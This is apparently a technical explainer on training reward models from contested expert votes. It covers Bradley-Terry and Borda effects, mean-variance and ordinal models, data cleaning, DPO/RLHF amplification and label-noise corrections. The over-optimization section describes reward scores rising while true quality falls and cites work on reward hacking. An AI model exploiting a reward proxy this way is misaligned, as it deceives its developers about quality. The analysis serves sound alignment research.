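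The formula treats low competence as randomness, which doesn't fit the example. Both β values are positive, so if the drug has the higher score, even the least competent clinician should accept it more than half the time. But in the paper's illustrative figures, 80 percent of early-career nurse practitioners override it. Singh and colleagues also propose sorting overrides by their likely cause and giving less weight to those caused by lack of skill, but clinicians don't label their overrides, so the system would have to infer the causes.

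The method could also give a competent clinician a low κ because she applies a different standard, since the scores would predict her choices poorly even if she had good reasons for them. Singh and colleagues acknowledge a related danger, that the method will amplify a bias shared by highly rated clinicians. Their safeguard is to check the finished scores against patients' outcomes and start again if the preferred actions lead to worse results. This check requires knowing whether an action caused an outcome, which is difficult because clinicians treat sicker patients differently.

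They have not yet published a test of the method. They say validation is underway, and the override rates in their examples are illustrative.

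## What does a reward model learn from contested verdicts?

A reward model trained on all the raters' votes can learn how often they prefer one answer to another. It usually can't learn whether a split vote means that the raters hardly cared or that they strongly disagreed. If the developer keeps only the majority verdict for each pair, the training data omits the split, and the model tends to overestimate how often raters prefer the winner.

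### One pair of answers

Most reward models give each answer a single score and rely on the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵈ)

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt. A gap of 0 between the scores means a 50 percent chance that a rater prefers A, a gap of 1 means 73 percent, and a gap of 3 means 95 percent. Training adjusts the scores to lower the cross-entropy loss. If a share q of the raters preferred A and the gap is d, the loss for that pair is

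loss = −q ln σ(d) − (1 − q) ln(1 − σ(d))

Suppose 100 physicians compare two replies to the worried parent, and 70 prefer the short one while 30 prefer the one that lists the warning signs. If d is the short reply's reward minus the other's, and q is the share of votes for the short reply, the slope of the loss with respect to d is σ(d) − q. The loss is therefore lowest when the predicted probability, σ(d), equals 70 percent, which happens when d is ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

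If the developer replaces the votes with the majority verdict, q becomes 1 and the second term disappears. The loss then keeps falling as the gap widens, so no finite gap minimizes it.

| Gap | Predicted share preferring the short reply | Loss with all votes | Loss with the majority verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.61 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 98% | 1.22 | 0.02 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 2.40 | 0.0003 |

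In practice, developers can limit the gap by adding regularization, a penalty on large scores, to the loss. The gap is also limited because the network generalizes across similar pairs, and their majority verdicts don't all favor the short reply. With three physicians per pair, the majority picks the short reply on about 78 percent of such pairs, and the gap settles near 1.29. With five, it settles near 1.64, so a larger panel makes the model overestimate the consensus more.

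*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared training on vote shares with training on majority verdicts, using MultiPref, the collection in which four people judged each pair. Training on vote shares gave smaller gaps. The paper then tested both models on PPE-P, a benchmark of real people's preferences, using the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always predicting 50 percent gives 0.25. The model trained on vote shares scored 0.236. The one trained on majority verdicts scored 0.295, which is worse than always predicting 50 percent.

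Vote shares don't show what caused a split. A 50/50 split gives a score gap of zero whether all the physicians found the two replies equally good and picked one at random, or half thought the short reply dangerous because it left out the warning signs and the other half thought the long one would frighten the parent. A 70/30 split is just as ambiguous, because every physician may lean slightly towards the short reply, or 70 percent may always choose it and 30 percent never. Asking the same physicians again would help distinguish these cases, but most preference data contain only one verdict per rater on each pair.

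### Three answers and the Borda count

With more than two answers, the reward model may not give the highest score to the answer that a majority prefers to each of the others. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies *hidden context*, which is anything that influences a verdict but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the rater is or which instructions she followed. The paper proves that when there is hidden context, Bradley-Terry scores rank answers by their *Borda count*, the average share of votes that an answer wins against the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, some regularization and a model that can give any answer any score.

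Suppose 60 percent of experts rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. The middle column below shows their votes, and the last column shows the predictions of a Bradley-Terry model fitted to those votes without a penalty.

| Comparison | Experts who prefer the first answer | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

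Answer A wins both of its votes, but the reward model gives answer B the highest score. With C's score set to 0, A gets 1.24 and B gets 1.55. The model can't match all three votes, because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. When the loss is lowest, each answer's predicted vote shares have the same total as its actual shares. These totals are 1.2 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C, and the scores follow the same order.

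*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) counts this among the known failures of the Borda count, since A beats every other answer head to head. But B may well be the better choice. Every expert ranks B first or second, whereas 40 percent rank A last. If those 40 percent rank A last because it could harm a patient, and the other 60 percent only find A slightly better written, most people would want the model to choose B. If the 60 percent have equally serious objections to B, A looks better. The rankings don't show how much is at stake for either group.

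Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for students from low-income families. If the chatbot is trained with a reward model based on users' choices, it mentions the grant less often, which helps most users a little and hurts the poorer ones a lot. Suppose the 80 percent who are well off rate an answer 5 with the grant information and 6 without it, and the other 20 percent rate it 10 and 2. The answer with the information would lose a vote by 80 to 20, but its average rating is higher, at 6.0 against 5.2. A model trained by least squares to predict ratings would learn these averages. This approach works only if raters use the scale in the same way, and the psychiatrists who scored mental health answers did not.

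A majority vote on each pair before training can also change the winner. In the example with three answers, a panel of three experts would prefer A to B on 64.8 percent of such pairs, and likewise A to C. A's total becomes 1.30 and B's 1.35, so B still comes first. With five experts per pair, the totals are 1.37 and 1.32, and A comes first. The panel size can therefore decide which answer wins, even if the developer chose it only to save money.

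The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60 percent falsely said they preferred C to B, B's total would drop to 0.8, and A would win with its 1.2. Paid experts may have little reason to do this for a single pair, but an expert who cares strongly about a professional standard could still mark down a rival answer on purpose.

The theorem only roughly describes real training. Most prompts in a preference dataset have only a few answers, and the network has to infer the rest from similar ones. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* adds, citing Dai and Fleisig, that an election has a fixed list of candidates, but a language model can produce an enormous range of related answers and changes as developers collect more data.

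### Score gaps on real split votes

Training on every vote should at least produce smaller reward gaps for contested pairs than for agreed ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets whose split votes they had traced mostly to things like length and format. They trained 8-billion-parameter models either on combined labels or on each rater's verdict as a separate example, then tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset.

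The models gave contested pairs score gaps similar to those of agreed pairs, even after training on every verdict. One model, trained to predict combined helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, had an average gap of 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 1.22 on contested pairs, and 0.86 on pairs that most raters called a tie. On contested pairs where each answer had at least one clear supporter, the average gap was 1.34, so the model treated these sharper disagreements even less like ties.

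Keeping every vote made the Bradley-Terry models less confident on contested pairs, but also on pairs where raters agreed. In MultiPref, the average probability they gave to the answer they scored higher fell from 79 to 67 percent on pairs where no rater had opposed the majority's choice. A model can fit the vote share of a pair it has seen, but for a new pair it has to predict from the text whether raters will disagree. A long answer paired with a short one may divide raters and still get a much higher score, if the model has learned that most people prefer detail.

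Zhang and colleagues then used small gaps to detect pairs on which raters clearly preferred different answers. The table gives the AUC for this test, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. It also shows how often each model's preferred answer matched an individual rater's verdict, which can't reach 100 percent when raters disagree. The models in the last three rows predict a distribution of scores instead of a single score.

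| Reward model | MultiPref: match with raters | MultiPref: detection | HelpSteer2: match with raters | HelpSteer2: detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority verdicts | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, method of Siththaranjan and colleagues | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, method of Zhang and colleagues | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
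| Distribution over scores from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Two larger public reward models did no better at detecting contested pairs on MultiPref, with AUCs of 0.494 and 0.400. The distribution models did better than chance, but even the best would rank a contested pair above an agreed one only about 65 percent of the time. The newer distribution models predicted raters' choices about as well as the Bradley-Terry models. If the test pairs resemble the full collections, only about 55 to 75 of the 500 had clear supporters on both sides, so each AUC could be off by roughly 0.08. The evidence that single scores are worse than guessing is therefore weak, but nothing suggests that they are useful for finding contested pairs.

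These results come mostly from general raters. Zhang and colleagues note that even MultiPref's "experts" qualified partly by having a degree. Physicians might disagree more about medical facts than about response length, and it is unclear whether a reward model would recognize those disagreements more easily.

### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models as judges to choose between answers, either to test other models or to label training data cheaply. These judges can declare a tie, so Zhang and colleagues checked whether they did so when people disagreed.

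| Human verdicts | Judge picked a winner, MultiPref | Judge picked a winner, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Contested | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Contested, with clear support for both answers | 76.0% | 65.0% |

The judge picked a winner about as often when people were sharply divided as when they agreed. In contested cases where one answer complied with a request and the other refused, it chose the complying answer 68 percent of the time and the refusal 18 percent. When both answers refused, it favoured refusals that recommended professional help and usually rejected those that flatly said the model could not comply.

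The same happened with unclear requests. On a ten-point scale, answers that covered several interpretations averaged 8.48, while answers that asked the user what they meant averaged 6.94. A physician might well want a chatbot to ask how old a feverish child is before giving advice, but a developer who relied on such a judge could train the chatbot not to ask.

Zhang and colleagues also used their model of 1-to-5 scores to look for contested prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by a language model. They read the 50 prompts their model marked as most divisive. For 21 of these, some models had complied and others had refused, and the benchmark's judge always preferred the complying answer.

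### Scores with a mean and a variance

One way to represent disagreement is to give each answer two numbers, a mean μ for its average appeal and a standard deviation s for how much that appeal varies between raters. If the appeal follows a bell curve and varies independently for the two answers,

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ converts its input into a probability, much as σ does. Suppose A and B both have a mean of 2, but s is 3 for A and 0.5 for B. They split the vote 50/50 against each other. Against a poor answer with a mean of 0 and s of 0.5, A wins only 74 percent of the votes and B wins 99.8 percent. Comparisons with other answers can thus reveal that A is the divisive one.

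Siththaranjan and colleagues tried this approach on data in which some raters had been instructed to choose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Their models were uncertain about answers on which the two goals conflicted, even though the models had no information about which instructions each rater had followed. A model could be similarly uncertain when half the experts misread a question.

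Comparisons do not determine the scale of the means and standard deviations. Fang and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number, leaves all the predicted votes unchanged. These changes alone would not alter the ranking of answers, but because raters only compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own scale. A standard deviation of 2 may therefore mean something different on one prompt than on another.

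The problem is worse when an answer appears in only one pair, which is common. A 70/30 vote then shows only that the gap between the means is 0.52 times the combined standard deviation. A small gap with little disagreement would fit that vote as well as a large gap with a lot of disagreement.

Graded verdicts help a reward model distinguish indifference from division on a single pair of answers. Zhang and colleagues trained their reward model on ties, slight preferences and clear preferences, with fixed boundaries between them. A difference in appeal of less than 0.5 counts as a tie, and one of more than 1.5 as a clear preference. If the difference averages 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, about 90 percent of raters will call a tie. If the standard deviation is 3, only 13 percent will, while 31 percent will clearly prefer one answer and 31 percent the other. Training on these grades may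 be why the model detected contested pairs better than the method of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which did not use ties or the strength of preferences.

### Anchors

Fang and colleagues fix the scale with additional labels, which they call *anchors*. These record whether an answer's quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂, which amounts to calling it bad, normal or good. Let z₁ and z₂ be the values that Φ turns into the shares of raters who place the answer above each threshold. Then

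s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and μ = τ₁ + s × z₁

For example, if the thresholds are −1 and 1, a reply that 16 percent of physicians call bad, 68 percent normal and 16 percent good has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A reply that 40 percent call bad, 20 percent normal and 40 percent good also has a mean of 0, but its standard deviation is about 4.

The researchers trained several reward models on four collections of split votes. The next table shows how often 3-billion-parameter models picked the right answer after training on two of them. RewardBench covers chat, safety and reasoning, and its right answers are mostly clearer than those in PPE-P. The anchored model used labels from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model.

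| Reward model | MultiPref: RewardBench | MultiPref: PPE-P | HelpSteer3: RewardBench | HelpSteer3: PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, vote shares | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Bradley-Terry, majority verdicts | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and variance, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and variance, with anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Without anchors, the mean-and-variance model was no better than an ordinary reward model, and its predicted mean and variance were strongly correlated. Adding anchors weakened that correlation and raised accuracy on RewardBench by several points. On PPE-P, which tests for real people's preferences, anchors made little difference, and among the models trained on MultiPref, the plain model that learned from vote shares did best.

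It is also unclear whether the improvement came from separating the mean from the variance. The comparison models did not receive the anchor labels, and an ordinary Bradley-Terry model might have improved as well if trained on them. The researchers made each answer's anchors by applying two cutoffs to a single score from another AI system, so the anchors contain no disagreement between people. The formulas above need several people to grade each answer, which a developer with a panel of physicians could arrange.

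HelpSteer3 comes closest to expert verdicts, but the results above combine its specialists' verdicts with those of general raters.

### Ordinal ratings

A bell curve can be wide, but it has only one peak. If half the psychiatrists rate an answer 2 and the other half rate it 8, a bell curve will put its peak at 5, a rating that none of them gave. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) avoids this by predicting a separate probability for each rating from 1 to 9. The chance that A beats B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn from B's:

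P(A preferred to B) = Σₛ p(A gets s) × P(B gets less than s)

Training raises this probability for the answer that the rater chose. The final score is the average rating under the predicted distribution.

A 32-billion-parameter model trained with this loss was 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points more accurate across the benchmarks than one trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Labels that marked answers as good, normal or bad also made the predicted ratings more reliable, reducing the average difference between the model's confidence and its accuracy from 10.6 to 5.2 percentage points.

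The paper argues that two-peaked distributions can capture disagreement between raters, but the reported experiments don't test this on split votes. The formula also handles ties poorly, because it counts equal ratings as a win for neither answer. Suppose raters find two answers equally good and choose between them at random. If the model gives both answers a 5, the probability that either one wins is zero, and the loss is infinite. The loss is lowest when the ratings never tie, for instance when one answer always gets a 5 and the other gets a 1 half the time and a 9 the other half. Training can therefore produce a two-peaked distribution, which suggests that raters disagree, even when they find the answers equally good.

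Individual ratings avoid this problem. Of the models that predict scores from 1 to 5, the one that best detected contested pairs in HelpSteer2 was trained on each rater's individual scores. A developer who wants to know which answers divide experts should therefore probably have several experts score each answer, rather than only asking which of two answers they prefer.

### The case for cleaning the data

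Many developers see split votes mainly as a sign of bad labels, and some of the best results come from removing them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources, kept 26 million, and trained ordinary Bradley-Terry models on them. The best model with 8 billion parameters averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large. An experimental version that was also trained on some of the discarded pairs, with the winner and loser swapped, averaged 88.6.

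Human annotators started the cleaning by checking facts with a search engine and having a language model run code to see whether it worked. Language models then labelled more pairs, guided by similar examples that people had already checked. In the last stage, which involved no people, the researchers kept most pairs whose label matched a reward model's prediction and had language models decide the rest.

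The quality of the pairs mattered far more than their number. In an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncleaned pairs did not improve on the initial model, whereas about 290,000 cleaned pairs beat the earlier record. Careful checking also helped more than asking people again. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their work raised the average score by 0.4 points. When they also had search engines, other tools and guidelines for each pair, it rose by 3.2 points. Many of the original labels were evidently errors that checking could reveal.

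On PPE-P, which measures agreement with people's preferences, accuracy also rose, from 64.2 percent for the earlier model to 77.3 percent. Cleaning therefore helps even with questions that have no provable answer. But a benchmark that records one winner per pair can't show whether a model has learned that a third of people would disagree with that choice.

The method can also remove legitimate dissent. Suppose a thousand similar pairs each carry one physician's verdict, with 700 for the short reply and 300 for the one with warning signs. A model trained on all of them will settle near the gap of 0.85. If a filter compares the verdicts with that model's predictions, it will keep the 700 and flag the 300. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the language models rechecking those 300 will often pick a winner. If they choose the short reply and the developer swaps the labels, all thousand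 verdicts in the data will favor it.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may not fully capture minority preferences and that some of the discarded pairs weren't wrong. Their annotators followed written guidelines for each pair rather than their own preferences, which makes verdicts more consistent whether or not the guidelines reflect what most experts want. The study didn't test the method on a panel of specialists. For physicians' verdicts, checking doses and other facts would probably bring similar benefits, but nobody can use a search engine to look up how much a worried parent should read.

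## What happens to a language model trained against such a reward?

A language model trained on noisy verdicts usually still improves, because random errors weaken the training signal without reversing it. But training also exaggerates any tendency in the verdicts. If a modest majority of raters prefer an answer, the model can end up giving it nearly every time, and if raters share an error, the model can learn to repeat it.

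### How verdicts change a language model

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the language model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so training maximizes

average score − β × KL

KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the trained model's answers have moved from the original model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The model that does best on this objective gives each answer a probability proportional to

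original probability × exp(score / β)

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model and uses the same relationship in reverse. It treats β × ln(new probability / original probability) as the answer's score and puts the scores into the Bradley-Terry formula. For a pair in which a rater preferred answer w to answer l,

loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β ln(π(l)/π₀(l)))

where π is the probability under the model in training and π₀ the probability under the original model.

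Suppose the original model is equally likely to give the worried parent the short reply or the one with warning signs, and 70 percent of physicians prefer the short one. The score gap is then 0.85. With β at 1, the trained model gives the short reply 70 percent of the time. With β at 0.5, it does so 84 percent of the time. With β at 0.1, a weak penalty, the figure is 99.98 percent, so almost no parent sees the warning signs that 30 percent of physicians wanted included. DPO gives the same figures if training runs to completion.

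### Over-optimization

Training can also amplify mistakes in the reward model that hardly matter beforehand. The simplest example is *best-of-n sampling*, in which the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest score from the reward model is chosen. Suppose one answer in a thousand is bad but mistakenly gets the highest possible score. A user who receives a single random answer will almost never see one of these. If the reward model picks from 100 answers, it will choose a bad one about 10 percent of the time, and with 1,000 answers, about 63 percent.

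*Over-optimization* means that the reward model's scores keep rising while the true quality of the answers falls. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether wrong labels make it worse. It used a setup from Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a large "gold" reward model takes the place of human annotators. The gold model labels pairs of answers, a much smaller reward model learns from those labels, and the gold model then judges the language model trained against the smaller one. Coste and colleagues added wrong labels to this setup by flipping 25 percent of the labels at random.

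They also trained five small reward models instead of one and compared three ways of combining the scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement,

combined score = mean − λ × variance

With best-of-n sampling from up to 12,500 answers, combining the scores of five reward models improved final quality by about 30 percent over a single reward model when the labels were clean, and by about 75 percent when a quarter of the labels were wrong. With wrong labels, averaging the scores still led to over-optimization, but taking the lowest score or penalizing variance did not, because a low score from one model was enough to keep an answer from being chosen.

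With reinforcement learning, these two cautious methods also needed a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2 to prevent over-optimization, and this larger penalty reduced quality considerably.

Using several reward models probably would not protect against errors that experts share. Coste and colleagues trained all five of their reward models on identical data and varied only the random starting point and the order of the examples. Their scores can therefore differ because of this randomness, but if every physician overlooked the same drug interaction, all five would learn to score the dangerous answer highly.

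Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of comparisons can support. In their model, the gain in true quality is at most

σ √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of true quality among possible answers, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If the gain grows with √ln M, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 11 percent. The developer should let K grow roughly in line with ln(pM), because letting it grow faster risks over-optimization.

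Experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and much smaller reward models fitted this pattern closely, including when the labels were noisy. But Aouad and colleagues drew the noisy labels from the Bradley-Terry formula, under which most errors fall on pairs of nearly equal quality, where choosing the wrong answer does little harm. An expert panel with a blind spot could be wrong about pairs where the difference matters.

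The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to check the finished model against new human judgements rather than rely on a high reward score.

### How much noise can training tolerate?

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how performance falls as the share of wrong labels rises. They trained a language model with 770 million parameters, small by today's standards, to summarize Reddit posts and answer users' requests. An 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the correct labels, and the researchers corrupted between 5 and 50 percent of them before training with DPO. They measured performance by how often the reward model preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

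Below 30 percent noise, each additional ten percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40 percent, ten more points lowered it by 20 to 30 points. One likely reason is the factor 1 − 2e from the earlier formula for random flips. Going from 10 to 20 percent noise removes a quarter of the remaining signal, while going from 40 to 50 percent removes all of it.

Training still helped at 45 percent noise, with win rates above one half. At 50 percent, where the labels carry no information, training made the model slightly worse. Three kinds of noise did similar damage at the same noise rate: labels flipped at random, labels flipped more often for close pairs, and errors from a reward model with random disturbances in its scores. None of them represented an error that raters share about a particular kind of answer.

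Stronger regularization did not help. Keeping only pairs with a clear winner helped unless the flips were completely random, even though the best threshold removed more than half of the data. This result has limited practical use because Gao and colleagues used the gold reward model to identify those pairs, and a developer who had such a model would not need the noisy verdicts.

Their estimate of 20 to 40 percent noise in real preference data probably overstates the share of errors. The lower end is close to the rate at which people disagreed with one another in the study by Zheng and colleagues. Even if every disagreement came from a mistake and the mistakes were independent, two raters who differ on 19 percent of pairs would each be wrong on only about 11 percent.

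### Undoing a known flip rate

If a developer knows the flip rate e, she can correct the loss for it. Let L(w,l) be the ordinary loss for a pair in which w is the recorded winner, and L(l,w) the loss with the two answers swapped. The corrected loss is

((1 − e) L(w,l) − e L(l,w)) / (1 − 2e)

Suppose e is 0.2, so 20 percent of labels are flipped, and the model scores the truly better answer 2 points higher. The ordinary loss is 0.13 with the correct label and 2.13 with the flipped one. The corrected loss is −0.54 with the correct label and 2.79 with the flipped one. Its average is 0.8 × (−0.54) + 0.2 × 2.79, or 0.13, the same loss that clean labels would have given.

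The correction works only on average. For a single pair, the corrected loss falls without limit as the model's confidence in the recorded winner rises, so a large network can lower the loss by memorizing individual labels.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, compared this correction, known as rDPO, with several alternatives. One is cDPO, which replaces each verdict with a soft label. IPO and Dr.DPO change the loss in other ways. Their own method, UDPO, takes the probability P that the model gives to the recorded winner and adjusts it for possible flips before calculating the loss. Leaving out a constant, the loss is

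−ln((1 − e)P + e(1 − P))

If the model is nearly certain that a label is wrong, this loss levels off, and the pair stops influencing training.

The researchers trained models on two public datasets, one of dialogues (HH) and one of summaries (TL;DR), after flipping none, 20 percent or 40 percent of the labels. The table shows how often GPT-5, used as the judge, chose the answers of a trained 3-billion-parameter model over those of the same model before preference training.

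| Method | HH: 0% flipped | HH: 20% | HH: 40% | TL;DR: 0% flipped | TL;DR: 20% | TL;DR: 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 85.4% | 80.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 64.6% | 56.1% |
| cDPO | 85.3% | 80.2% | 70.9% | 69.6% | 61.0% | 57.0% |
| IPO | 85.6% | 89.3% | 80.0% | 86.5% | 80.3% | 69.3% |
| rDPO | 88.0% | 89.3% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 83.5% | 77.3% |
| Dr.DPO | 88.2% | 88.2% | 81.6% | 86.8% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
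| UDPO | 90.8% | 90.4% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 85.3% | 77.2% |

When 40 percent of the labels were flipped, ordinary DPO lost about 16 points on each dataset compared with no flips, while rDPO lost 4 on one and 9 on the other. The datasets already contained some wrong labels before the flipping. If a quarter were wrong, flipping 40 percent at random would bring the total to 45 percent.

Small differences between the methods are weak evidence that one is better than another. IPO's win rate on HH rose by almost four points when a fifth of the labels were flipped, though wrong labels can hardly have improved the model. IPO also did far better than DPO on the unaltered summaries without correcting for a flip rate, so the corrected methods' lead there may not come from the correction.

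Wang and colleagues also trained reward models and used them to pick the best of 20 answers. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model on HH, answers picked by an ordinary reward model won 63.4 percent of comparisons when no labels were flipped, but only 43.9 percent when 40 percent were flipped. At that noise level, using the reward model was worse than not selecting, so the finding that training still helps at 45 percent noise does not hold in every case. With their corrected loss, the win rate at 40 percent flipped labels was 58.2 percent.

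### When the minority is not wrong

These corrections assume that each pair has a truly better answer and that every verdict for the other is an error. Wang and colleagues make this assumption explicit by setting to 1 the true probability that people prefer the better answer. If the annotators in the minority have good reasons for their verdicts, the correction removes a real preference.

Suppose a share q of physicians prefer the short reply. A model that fits the votes perfectly will predict q. After correction for a flip rate e, it will predict (q − e) / (1 − 2e), capped at 100 percent.

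| Physicians who prefer the short reply | No correction | Corrected for 20% flips | Corrected for 30% flips | Corrected for 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 58% | 63% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% | 67% | 75% | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

If the developer treats the dissent of 30 percent of physicians as labeling error, the reward model learns that all physicians prefer the short reply. The reward gap between the two replies then grows without limit, and even a strong KL penalty will not keep the language model producing the reply with warning signs.

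Wang and colleagues recommend choosing a high value of e, the assumed rate of wrong labels, when the true rate is unknown, because training with their loss still identifies the better answer if the labels are cleaner than assumed. This advice is sound for questions with a right answer but risky for contested ones, because setting e to 40 percent turns any majority of 60 percent or more into unanimity.

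Other recent work models noise more realistically but keeps the same assumption. *CleanRM* (2026) lets the flip rate vary from case to case but still assumes a hidden true preference behind each verdict. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) puts the noise in HH at 39 percent and notes that ambiguous prompts produce more disagreement. We would also expect this if many of the "errors" were reasonable readings of an unclear request. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) flips labels at random to represent verdicts that are "noisy, subjective, or contradictory". Random flips imitate carelessness fairly well, but they don't represent the physicians who want parents to see warning signs, because those physicians would choose that reply consistently.

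### Wrong labels in a medical benchmark

Some medical questions have a right answer, and better labels clearly help with those. Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) examined MedCalc-Bench in *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*. The benchmark contains about 11,000 questions that require a model to calculate a medical score from a patient's notes. GPT-4 had extracted the facts from each note, and scripts had calculated the score from them.

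The researchers estimate that at least 27 percent of the original test labels were wrong or impossible to calculate. In one case GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin, and one script counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness, twice. Some questions had no answer because the calculation did not apply to the patient. The researchers had five copies of a newer language model recalculate each score with web search and a code tool, and kept the result if at least four agreed, or if three agreed and a fourth was close.

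The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model. One copy was rewarded for matching the original labels and the other for matching the recalculated ones. The training was otherwise identical, and the rewards came directly from the labels, without a reward model. Three physicians independently worked out the answers to 50 test questions, with one physician answering each question.

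| | Original labels | Recalculated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that matched the physician (50 questions) | 20% | 74% |
| Model's accuracy before training (50 questions) | 28% | 28% |
| Model's accuracy after training (50 questions) | 38.4% | 51.9% |
| Model's accuracy against recalculated labels (887 questions) | 62.6% | 71.4% |

The 13.5-point gap exaggerates the usual benefit, because the researchers drew the 50 questions from those on which the two sets of labels differed most. The gap on all 887 questions was 8.7 points, but that test used the recalculated labels as the answer key, which favours the model trained on labels made the same way. That model's advantage was about one point on three related sets of medical questions.

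Ye and colleagues give an error range of 10.6 to 16.6 points for the main gap. That range is too narrow for a test with 50 questions, where a gap of 13.5 points is about seven answers. It probably reflects only how much accuracy varied between stages of training. The direction of the gap is still convincing, since it was the same on the larger test.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the damage came from systematic errors, such as the faulty script's, and how much from random slips. A third copy trained on labels with the same number of random errors would have separated the two. Language models produced both sets of labels, so the study also provides little evidence about physicians' own labelling errors.

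### Training on contested ratings

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on real disagreement, though among members of the public rather than experts. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to gender-related prompts from 1 to 5 on qualities such as toxicity. About three people rated each of 1,761 answers, and the raters disagreed on 85 percent of the answers.

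The researchers combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and trained seven language models on each version with DPO. They then used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to score how toxic the trained models' answers were.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| All individual ratings | −0.242 |
| Average, rounded to the nearest step | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
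| First rater only | −0.146 |
| Only answers with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that preserving disagreement reduces toxicity about 53 percent more than taking a majority vote. But the rounded average of the ratings did almost as well, and it doesn't preserve disagreement, since ratings of 1, 3 and 5 become a 3, just as three ratings of 3 do. The advantage therefore seems to come from using every rater's judgment of the degree of toxicity, whereas a majority vote discards some of that information.

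The amount of training data may matter too. Requiring unanimity leaves only about 15 percent of the answers, and that alone could explain its poor result. The amount of data cannot explain why averaging the ratings beat using only the first rater's, since both methods keep one rating per answer.

How the researchers combined ratings affected toxicity more than whose ratings they used. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's, less than half the difference between models trained on all ratings and models trained on the majority vote. Lower toxicity is only one goal, though, and the experiment doesn't show whether raters who had disagreed with the majority found the resulting models better.

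Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that choosing one winner per prompt can discard answers that most people accept. For example, one can date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They had 20 Malaysian participants judge whether answers to 107 prompts were acceptable, with three answers per prompt and three participants judging each. On 79 percent of the prompts, at least two answers were acceptable to a majority.

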